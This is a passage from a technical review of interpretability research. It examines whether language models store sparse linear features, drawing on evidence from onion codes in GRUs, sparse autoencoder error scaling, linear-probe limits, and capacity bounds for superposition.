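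A linear classifier also can't recover the second token from this code. The four states lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. Along that line the first token is A, A, B, B, so one threshold separates the As from the Bs. The second token is A, B, A, B, which would take more than one threshold.

An SAE could still reconstruct all four of these states exactly, with one dictionary entry for A and one for B, because the features add. The latent for A would fire whether A came first or second, and a researcher would probably mistake its coefficient for the strength of A.

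A better dictionary can't fix this, because separate entries for "A first" and "A second" would have the same direction, and dictionary entries differ only in direction. One could give each whole sequence its own entry, since the four states point in four different directions. But for sequences of nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols, this would take about 20 trillion entries, and none of them would represent a token at a position.

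Even if a defender treated the whole memory as one multidimensional feature, which Olah's revised definition allows, two points on one ray would still differ in meaning unless the network stored the length of the sequence somewhere else. For example, the one-token sequence "A" has the state $(1, 0)$, which is on the same ray as the state $(1.4, 0)$ for "A A".

In the trained networks, unlike the toy model, the learned scale $s_j$ has a separate value for each coordinate, so the vectors for A in first and second place need not be exactly parallel. If they were far from parallel, a defender of the hypothesis could list 270 features, one for each of 30 tokens at each of nine positions, and describe the code as ordinary superposition with severe interference. The hypothesis's claims about addition and scaling would then hold, and only its claim of linear accessibility would fail.

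The linear probe's failure doesn't rule this out. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features stored in a single dimension, where a decoder with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The gates are better evidence for the onion code, because they closed together, shrinking all coordinates at a similar rate. Measuring the angles between the vectors would be a more direct test. If the vectors are nearly parallel, these networks are a counterexample to the scaling rule.

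### Whether the result is confined to small recurrent networks

One objection is that nobody needs to interpret a GRU with 64 units, and that the larger networks in the same experiment used linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues concede part of this, noting that an onion code suits a list that the network reads back in order, but can't provide general storage from which later computation can take any item at any time.

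Size is only part of the cause, though. GRUs trained without feedback did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, so they could not use those outputs to peel off the tokens. With 64 units, they still solved the task. In these networks, the edit on pair subspaces worked 95% of the time and a linear probe decoded 89% of sequences, compared with 1% for both in the networks with feedback. So 64 units are enough for a linear code, and the networks learned the onion code when feedback made it usable.

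At 48 units, the networks without feedback had trouble with the task. This fits the threshold that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found for sparse coding, which needs about 61 dimensions to represent nine active features out of 270. An onion code only has to distinguish 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models may be under similar pressure, because they have far more features than dimensions. Language models also receive their own outputs as input.

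No one has shown that this pressure produces onion codes in a language model. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable it computes with in a non-linear form. (Atticus Geiger is also an author of the GRU paper.) The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the work they cite searched with linear maps, which would have missed one.

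Researchers who build dictionaries have mostly kept assuming that features follow the scaling rule. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites the GRU result as a counterexample but keeps the assumption. This is reasonable for a practical tool, but the resulting SAEs can't be used to test it.

### Magnitude in transformers and state-space models

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, normalise their activations, unlike these GRUs. A common method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates before each attention or MLP sublayer. Doubling the activation's length therefore barely changes the sublayer's input. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) explains this effect for the vectors that attention compares.

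This is a principled reason to expect that the overall length of an activation carries no information, but it does not exclude onion codes. If we divide each state in the two-token example by its length, "A" and "A A" become identical, but "A B" becomes $(0.93, 0.37)$ and "B A" becomes $(0.37, 0.93)$, which are still easy to tell apart. Normalisation removes the common scale and keeps the ratio between the tokens' magnitudes. The successful onion probe on the GRUs normalised its input at each step.

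Normalisation could still make peeling harder. In most transformers, a sublayer reads a normalised copy of the activation but adds its output to the original. To remove A cleanly, the sublayer would have to match the size of A in the original, which it can't recover from the normalised copy. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness". A network could avoid the problem by keeping its scales fixed and learning the right amount to subtract.

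Attention is probably a better reason to expect transformers to differ from recurrent networks. A transformer keeps separate activations for every earlier token and can attend to them later, so it has less need to compress a sequence into one vector.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that computing the score of each possible next token as a linear function of a language model's final activation favours features with a fixed direction and a variable strength. But the GRUs also had a linear output layer. For such a layer to work, only the next token has to stand out, so the rest of the sequence can remain at smaller scales until it has to be output. The argument is therefore more convincing for features that determine a model's next output than for features it stores for later.

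Experiments on transformers have mostly tested the overall length of activations. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, rotated or rescaled Pythia 410M's activations by the same distance. For small changes, rotation increased the model's prediction loss 43 times as much as rescaling did. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found that changing the direction of one component of the activation did more damage than shrinking it.

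Length still mattered for grammar. A larger rescaling reduced Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while a rotation of the same size left it at 87.9%. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, the prediction-loss result was reversed, and small rescalings did about five times as much damage as rotations.

That reversal shows that one can infer little from the presence of normalisation, but it doesn't show that TinyLlama stores information in an activation's length. Rescaling an activation also changes its size relative to what later layers add to it, which could do damage by itself. In Pythia, length alone identified a word's part of speech 30% of the time, compared with 17% by chance and 82% for direction alone.

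*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) looked more directly for a magnitude code in attention heads that write a signal for how far a token is from the start of the text. The signal's length correlated only weakly with position, at no more than 0.31. This is little evidence against a magnitude code, because the length first fell and then rose. But the signal's coefficient along one fixed axis moved steadily from positive to negative, while its coefficient along a second axis traced an arc. The heads therefore used a two-dimensional curve, like those in circular and curved features, rather than a magnitude code.

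Onion codes are more likely in state-space models such as Mamba because these models, like GRUs, compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained probes on the final state of a small Mamba model, but they always predicted the most common class. An onion code could cause this, but the state could also have lost the information or hold it in another form the probes can't read.

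*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on Mamba and found a latent that responded to parts of web addresses, timestamps and hyphens. It suggests that Mamba's limited state forces these unrelated details to share a feature. However, an SAE would not reveal a code based on scale, for the reason shown in the two-token example. Training Mamba on the repetition task and applying the same three edits would test for such a code more directly.

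### Why a non-linear rival needs limits

Non-linear tools could find features that linear ones may miss, but a search with no limits on those tools will always succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

To run the test, researchers choose a variable in the algorithm and an invertible function, called an alignment map, that converts activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the variable. The researchers run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The edit on position subspaces in the GRUs was such a test, with a rotation as the alignment map.

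The paper proves that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. Two important assumptions are that different inputs give different activations and that every output can be reached from some activation at each layer. The map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variable, and, after a swap, produce an activation that leads to the required output. Because the map does the computation, a perfect match reveals almost nothing about how the network works.

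In practice, swaps could succeed even when the network did not solve the task. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the same kind of name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. When the alignment map was a reversible neural network, swaps succeeded 100% of the time on models with random weights.

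The same problem appeared in a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer linearly available there. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, but these maps also reached over 80% on an untrained copy of the network.

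By this standard, researchers could find almost any non-linear feature in almost any network, so finding one would not count against linear representation. Geiger and colleagues connect this problem to an earlier argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost anything implements any computation if the mapping between physical and computational states is loose enough. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, which researchers have to justify.

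One could require the map to work on new cases. The Pythia maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were absent from training. Requiring the map to be linear is not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps also produce spurious features by linking parts of the network that have no causal connection. Through one such map, the gender of a subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

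The onion edit is far more restricted than the maps that succeeded on random models. For a 64-unit GRU, it consists of 30 token vectors and four vectors that set the scales, or 2,176 numbers. The linear edit that failed had a 64-by-64 rotation and a table assigning coordinates to positions. The onion edit can also fail, as it succeeded only 41% of the time on 64-unit networks trained without feedback. Its formula for the scale also allows a harder test, which is to fit it on the first six positions and use it to edit the last three.

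## The part of the activations that dictionaries do not explain

Every SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained. If language models store some information in a format that SAEs cannot represent, such as an onion code, some of that information could be in the unexplained part.

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah offered an explanation more favourable to the hypothesis. He suggested that networks may have a vast number of features too rare for current dictionaries to capture. An SAE with 13 million latents had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah called these missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks and thought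 the rarest might never be found.

The rival explanation is that part of the activation is not a sparse sum. It might be dense, with many components active at once, or non-linear. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of their SAEs fell with dictionary size along a curve that levelled off above zero. They suggested dense structure, such as random noise, as a possible cause.

### Predicted error as dictionaries widen

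Suppose that features are perpendicular and equally strong, and that the $i$-th most common one is active on a share of inputs proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with $\alpha > 0$. An SAE with $N$ latents does best to learn the $N$ most common features. The variance it misses is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

On Olah's explanation, then, each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error by the same factor, and the error approaches zero. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath derive this result in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. If the activations also have a part that no SAE of practical size can learn, the error levels off at a floor $E_\infty$:

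$$E(N) = E_\infty + A N^{-\alpha}.$$

Unexplained variance can level off above zero even when the hypothesis is true. If each activation is a sum of 200 equally strong features and the SAE can use only 60 latents per activation, it will miss about 70% of the variance, unless it has separate latents for whole combinations of features. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports a real example from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The best SAE with 32 active latents explained 72.0% of the variance, and the fitted curve levels off at 76.0%. But an SAE with a quarter as many latents in total explained 76.3% with about 100 active, so the plateau came at least partly from the limit on active latents.

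The amount of training data can also limit which features a dictionary learns. Koriagin and colleagues point out that, if samples are independent, a feature with frequency $p$ is absent from $U$ training activations with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens has an 85% chance of being absent from 160 million activations, which was enough data for their largest dictionary to come close to its best score. Adding latents without adding data would not recover a feature missing from the data.

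### How much current dictionaries leave out

Explained variance can make the unexplained part of the activations look much smaller than it is. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% unexplained by this measure.

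They also trained SAEs on activations without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models. Their dictionaries had only four latents per dimension, so larger ones would probably leave less error. These results are hard to compare with other work because, as Shi and colleagues warn, published figures for "dark matter" measure different quantities.

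### Linear and non-linear error

The most detailed study of the remainder is by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be an SAE's error on the activation $x$. The researchers found the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation, apart from a constant, and split the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{non-linear error}} .$$

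When an SAE is missing a feature, the resulting error tends to be a linear function of the activation. If the missing feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error is exactly the projection of the activation onto that direction, and projection is a linear operation.

Across public SAEs for several layers of Gemma 2, the linear part accounted for between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error. Engels and colleagues then compared seven SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 to one million latents and about 60 active at a time. In the journal version of the paper, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted the unexplained share of variance with

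$$E(N) = 0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}.$$

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction left 12.2% of the variance unexplained at every width. These two results divide the unexplained variance into three parts.

| Part of the variance | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents | Extrapolated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that falls with width | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Linear error that does not fall | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
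| Non-linear error | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total | 31.1% | 21.9% | 18.6% |

The error that falls as SAEs get wider behaves as Olah's explanation predicts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose SAEs on the same model, and that less of this error was linear. We would expect this if general-purpose SAEs lack room for the specialised features of medicine.

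Rare features could also be numerous enough to account for the rest of the variance. If 60 equally strong features explain 80% of it, the unexplained 20% corresponds to about 15 more active features on a typical token. If each of these occurs less than once in a million tokens, there must be at least 15 million, far fewer than the billion or so that Olah's estimate suggests. But rarity alone doesn't explain why the curve flattens.

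The flattening is less certain than the formula makes it look. The table below compares the fitted curve with a pure power law that has no floor and matches the curve at the smallest and largest widths.

| Latents | Fitted curve with a floor | Power law without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| 131,000 | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| 1 million | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| 16 million | 20.0% | 17.4% |
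| 1 billion | 19.0% | 12.3% |

Within the range that Engels and colleagues measured, the two curves differ by only about one percentage point. Small differences in how well each SAE was trained could produce a gap of that size. As SAE width increased, the non-linear error stayed roughly flat in the middle layers they examined but fell somewhat in four other layers.

### Why non-linear error does not imply non-linear features

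An SAE is a non-linear function of the activation because each latent fires only above a threshold, so its error can be non-linear even when the features are linear. Suppose the activation is $a f$, where $f$ is a single feature and its strength $a$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The SAE has learned $f$ exactly, but its latent fires only when $a$ is above 0.5. The error has size $a$ below the threshold and zero above it. The best linear fit to this error explains only 20% of its variance, so the other 80% counts as non-linear.

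Superposition can create non-linear error even without a threshold. Engels and colleagues generated activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active, and simulated an SAE by removing some of the directions. The simulated SAE represented the remaining features without error, but its reconstruction and the linear prediction together still failed to explain all the variance. They explained the least when the SAE had an intermediate number of features. A linear map can't fully separate the missing features from the known ones when their directions overlap.

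Their method worked better on a second kind of artificial data. They took the reconstructions of a real SAE, which are sparse sums by construction, and treated them as activations. They added noise to these activations to simulate a dense part, and to the SAE's new reconstructions to simulate its mistakes. The estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the first noise, and the estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the second.

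From this evidence, the researchers propose that the SAE itself introduces most of the non-linear error. The dense part of the activation would then appear mostly in the linear error that doesn't fall with width, which is 6.4% of the variance in Gemma, or about a third of the extrapolated floor. So the non-linear share, although larger, is probably weaker evidence against the sparse linear format. I would not treat 6.4% as a firm estimate, because it depends on the same uncertain extrapolation and on a method that failed on random directions.

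Some evidence suggests that the two parts of the error differ in kind. If an error is a sum of perpendicular features with fixed strengths $s_i$, its squared length is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. A linear probe can compute this exactly with the vector $\sum_i s_i f_i$. Linear probes predicted the squared length of the linear error much better than that of the non-linear error. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the non-linear error unexplained, and the latents from the linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences suggest that the non-linear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they don't show what it contains instead.

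### Better inference and information from earlier components

If thresholds caused most of the non-linear error, a better encoder should remove it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative search for the best latents in the same dictionary, and kept the number of active latents the same. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the non-linear part hardly changed.

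The encoder's thresholds are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but a wrong dictionary could still cause the error. In the planted-feature experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, better inference couldn't compensate for wrong dictionary directions either. Choosing a few entries from a dictionary is a non-linear operation, so a wrong dictionary can produce non-linear error even with perfect inference.

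The limit on active latents could be another cause. In the Gemma SAEs, non-linear error fell when more latents were active, but in the middle layers it barely changed with width. This pattern would be expected if the limit were too low.

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the layer-20 SAE's error using SAEs on the components that feed into layer 20, namely the attention and MLP sublayers and the previous layer's activation. Each of these SAEs predicted between 6 and 10% of the total error and between 4 and 14% of the non-linear error, so the dictionaries of earlier components capture some of what the layer-20 SAE misses. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of its non-linear error, but this figure is partly an artefact because the error is the activation minus that output.

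### The cost to the model's output

The part of the activations that dictionaries miss affects the network's predictions. In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, and GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. More recent methods have reduced the damage but not eliminated it. Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, and their reconstructions harmed the model up to 44% less than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

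Engels and colleagues tested how the linear and non-linear parts of the SAE's error affect Gemma's performance by adding each part separately to the SAE's reconstruction. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. So the non-linear error isn't just noise that the network ignores. But this doesn't show that the error contains non-linear features, because performance would also suffer if the SAE misestimated the strength of a linear feature.

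Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size, which seemed to show that the errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up work found that this gap disappears when the errors are compared with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Random changes raise the loss less than changes in directions that occur in the model's own activations, so Gurnee's result is weak evidence about whether the errors contain special structure.

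### How curved features change the scaling

Curved features could make an SAE's error fall more slowly without setting a minimum, because the SAE may keep using new latents on a common curved feature instead of learning rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that with $n$ latents the error on a curved feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. Whether the SAE keeps adding latents to that feature depends on whether this error falls more slowly than error falls from learning new features.

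- If $\alpha < \beta$, the total error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, and the number of discovered features grows in proportion to $N$.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, the total error falls only as $N^{-\beta}$, and the number of discovered features grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all others were simple directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the remaining latents were used on the curved feature.

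The researchers could not establish which case applies to real SAEs. Spheres in six to eight dimensions gave $\beta \approx 0.05$, but only when every point was the same distance from zero. When the distance varied, as it should if length expresses a feature's strength, the SAE stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Their estimate of $\alpha$ doesn't settle the question either. They measured how quickly the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents decline with rank and took the exponents, 0.57 and 0.74, as estimates of $\alpha$. By their own formula, the exponent is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative.

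They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. Latents that tile a small region should have nearly identical directions, but few of the Gemma Scope latents did. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for curvature. It analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Widening the dictionary reduced error less in layers with more curved activations. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly error fell with width. It also predicted held-out layers better than layer depth did.

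They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes whose dimension and curvature they set separately. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed the flat shapes almost perfectly, but this was an easy control, because a flat shape with at most 16 dimensions needs no more than the 32 latents that the SAEs could use at once.

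Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers of the real models, and the amount of training varied with dictionary width. They leave open whether the floor would persist in much larger dictionaries. Their measure could also detect curvature when sparse linear features switch on and off, because the activations would then lie on many flat pieces at angles to one another. Even a truly curved feature can satisfy Olah's revised definition.

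### A floor that would count against the hypothesis

The data favour a mixed explanation. Some of the missing variance consists of learnable features, as Olah proposed, but in Gemma most of the error at one million latents shows little sign of disappearing as dictionaries get wider. Much of that error could come from SAE mistakes and too few active latents, and some could come from a dense or non-linear part of the activations. Olah's explanation cannot be tested if its defenders can attribute any remaining error to still rarer features, so they need to predict how fast the error should fall.

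A well-trained dictionary of 16 million latents would already help show whether the error on the Gemma layer has a floor, because at that size the curve with a floor predicts 20.0% unexplained variance and the curve without one predicts 17.4%. A floor would refute the claim about format only if it remained when researchers increased the data and training along with the width, and when they repeated the measurement with 60, 120 and 240 active latents. They would also need to run the same procedure on planted features with realistic frequencies and overlaps. If the error on the planted features kept falling towards zero while the error on real activations stopped at, say, 10% for every limit on active latents, rare features and poor training would no longer be plausible explanations.

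That result would refute the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a single direction. It would refute the revised version only if the floor also persisted in dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces, since those could represent a circle or a curve without using many separate directions to cover it.

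## Whether networks compute with the features they store

Even if a network's activations have a sparse linear format, the network might not compute with its features. Researchers often infer that a network "has" some property when a linear probe can detect it. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the property, and it is weaker evidence about format than it seems.

### Why an accurate probe shows so little

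A linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Each neuron in a random network computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and the probe takes a weighted sum of these functions. With enough neurons, such a sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) develops this point using a 2007 theorem about random features. Under mild conditions, adding enough random neurons makes the best probe's error arbitrarily small.

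A probe can be accurate on two very different kinds of network. In the first, the probed property is one of the main things that the activations vary with. In the second, it is one of countless quantities that a linear function could extract from the activations, and most of their variation has nothing to do with it. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first case a linear world model and propose three tests to distinguish it from the second.

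Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's input and output. It predicts the activation $x$ from the properties $z$ and measures the share of variance explained:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - Wz - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ give the best linear prediction. Suppose a property varies along one direction, and nine unrelated things vary just as much along nine other directions. A probe can read the property perfectly, but the property explains only 10% of the activation. Since $r$ properties can never explain more variance than the $r$ largest principal components do, the researchers also report the score as a share of that ceiling.

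Spectral concentration measures how well the properties predict the leading principal components, with each component weighted equally. Out-of-distribution transfer measures how well a probe trained on one kind of input works on another kind in which the same properties look different.

In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues generated inputs from two hidden numbers and passed them through small networks. With about 100 neurons, probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly from both trained and untrained networks. With 1,024 neurons, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.78 for one trained to output the two numbers. It rose to 0.99 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the network to store the numbers along its main directions. Without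 the penalty, about a fifth of the variance remained unrelated to the numbers, even though the task required no other output.

The researchers then tested DINOv3, an image model from Meta, on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, drawn in two styles. The properties were the twelve coordinates that give these figures' positions in the scene.

| Test | Pretrained DINOv3 | Random weights |
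|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy ($R^2$) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of the ceiling (one style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration (32 components) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Probe correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

A better-tuned probe raised the random network's accuracy to 0.66, fairly close to the pretrained model's, but the two networks' reverse predictivity differed by a factor of about ten. The pretrained model was still far from being a linear world model. Probes were more accurate on larger versions of DINOv3, but the properties explained less of those versions' activations. Results were similar on photographs of celebrities, where reverse predictivity was about a third of the ceiling. On two standard sets of synthetic images, the pretrained model had more accurate probes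 but lower reverse predictivity than the random network, partly because the random network's activations varied along very few directions.

A low score on these tests doesn't count against the sparse linear feature hypothesis. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that properties score low if they are stored faithfully along a curve or along sparse directions with little variance. The hypothesis even predicts low reverse predictivity. If activations are sums drawn from 10,000 equally common and equally strong features, any twelve of them account for only about 0.12% of the variance. The transfer test is more relevant because a feature with a fixed direction should keep that direction when the drawing style changes. The drop from 0.91 to 0.65 means the probes relied partly on something specific to one style.

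### Why counting concepts cannot refute the hypothesis

A language model seems to represent millions of concepts, though its activations have only a few thousand dimensions. These concepts could still be linear features, because superposition mathematically allows a network to store more features than it has dimensions.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* studies how many dimensions $d$ a network needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. Non-linear readout needs $d$ proportional to $k \ln(m/k)$, a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For linear readout, the paper proves that $d$ proportional to $k^2 \ln m$ is enough and that nearly as many dimensions are necessary. Adding a threshold to the linear readout, like a neuron's, makes little difference.

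The proof that $k^2 \ln m$ is enough is short. Choose feature directions whose overlaps are all smaller than $\varepsilon/k$. With at most $k$ features active, each at a strength of at most 1, the total interference in any reading stays below $\varepsilon$. Random directions have such small overlaps if $d$ is about $4k^2 \ln m/\varepsilon^2$, which gives

$$m \approx e^{\,d\varepsilon^2/4k^2}.$$

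For a fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$, doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of features.

This guarantee covers every possible combination of $k$ features, including the unluckiest. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only that the reader work on a typical input. With random directions and no other noise, it is then enough that

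$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that any of the $m$ readings is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The requirement now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. The table applies both formulas to a million features, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and, for typical inputs, $\delta = 1\%$.

| Features active at once | Dimensions for a typical input | Dimensions for every input |
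|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 3,100 | 88,000 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 2.2 million |

The formula for typical inputs gives a model with 4,096 dimensions room for more than 600 million features if 20 are active at once. Listing the concepts that a model represents therefore couldn't refute the hypothesis, since even hundreds of millions would fit. The number of features active at once matters far more, because the same formula guarantees room for fewer than 2,000 features if 40 are active instead of 20.

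But a high count of active features wouldn't refute the hypothesis either, because these figures are guarantees for random directions, and trained networks could exceed them. A trained network can assign directions that reinforce each other to features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December". It might also read features in several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, which would let them recover features that no single linear reading could.

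Similar feature directions wouldn't refute the hypothesis either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes the direction in which a network writes a feature from the direction it uses to read the feature. For a linear reader to work, the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction has to be small. Suppose we start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add the same long vector to every writing direction and a different long vector, perpendicular to the first, to every reading direction. The writing directions become nearly parallel to each other, and each feature's reading direction becomes nearly perpendicular to its own writing direction, but a linear reader still works. This can't happen if all the vectors have length close to 1.

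### Latents that match a feature but never fire

SAEs also read features through the encoder and write them separately through the decoder. Researchers who plant features usually check only whether the decoder directions match the planted features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether the matching latents also respond to those features.

The test used a toy model that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and then reconstructed them. The model kept only 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, each with 128 latents. One, with four latents active, recovered all 22 features. The other, with 13 active, was deliberately poor. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each feature alone, switched off its matching latent, and compared the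 change in that feature's output with the average change in the others.

| SAE | Features recovered | Matching latent never fired | Median effect on the target, relative to other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (4 active) | 22 of 22 | 2 | 134 times |
| Poor (13 active) | 18 of 22 | 3 | 68 times |

Most recovered features therefore passed the causal test, but even a similarity of 0.9998 did not guarantee that a feature would pass. The paper's abstract gives a much higher failure rate of 77% for the poor SAE, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 features, including many whose best match had a similarity below 0.90.

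All five failures have the same cause. The toy model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the best match for both members of a pair was the same latent. A latent can't be negative in this design, so it fired for one feature and never for the other. A comparison that took the sign of the similarity into account would not have matched the second feature to that latent. The audit examined only the closest match for each feature, so it may have missed another latent with a slightly lower similarity that detected the second feature. The result is more evidence of a flaw in a common way of scoring dictionaries than of a failure to learn the features.

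The same latents worked very well for steering. When Bal set them to negative values, the undetected features increased in the output, and this effect was 143 to 310 times as large as the average effect on other features. Successful steering with a latent is therefore no evidence that researchers can use its activity to detect when the feature is present.

Bal also tried the test on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent above a much lower similarity threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. The toy model's output layer reads the stored features by design, so the audit tests whether a dictionary finds features that a network uses, not whether language models compute with sparse features.

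### Computing in superposition

Storing many features in superposition is easier than computing new ones from them. Consider a feature that should be active only when two others are. If each input is 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute this "AND" as

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With one neuron per pair, a thousand features would need about half a million neurons.

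In 2024, Hänni and colleagues constructed a network, described in a survey by Shi and colleagues, that uses the same neurons to compute the AND of many pairs of features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it fires only when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives approximately their AND. Suppose each connection has a 1% chance of existing and five features are active. If both features in the pair are among the five, the average is about 1.03. If only one is, the average is about 0.04, because another active feature occasionally sets off one of the neurons. Only about one neuron in 10,000 connects to both features, so the network has to be wide, but the required width grows much more slowly than the number of pairs.

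The guarantee applies when few features are active. It shows what is possible but doesn't give a practical size, because the width in the theorem grows with the eighth power of a logarithm. For a million inputs, that power is about 25 billion, before any constant factors.

Computing every pair is also an unusually regular task. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. With $w$ neurons, such a network can produce at most on the order of $w^2/\log w$ outputs, far below the exponential number of features it could store, because its weights must specify which list to compute and can hold only a limited amount of information. This limit would apply whatever format the features had, so it can't be used to test whether they are linear.

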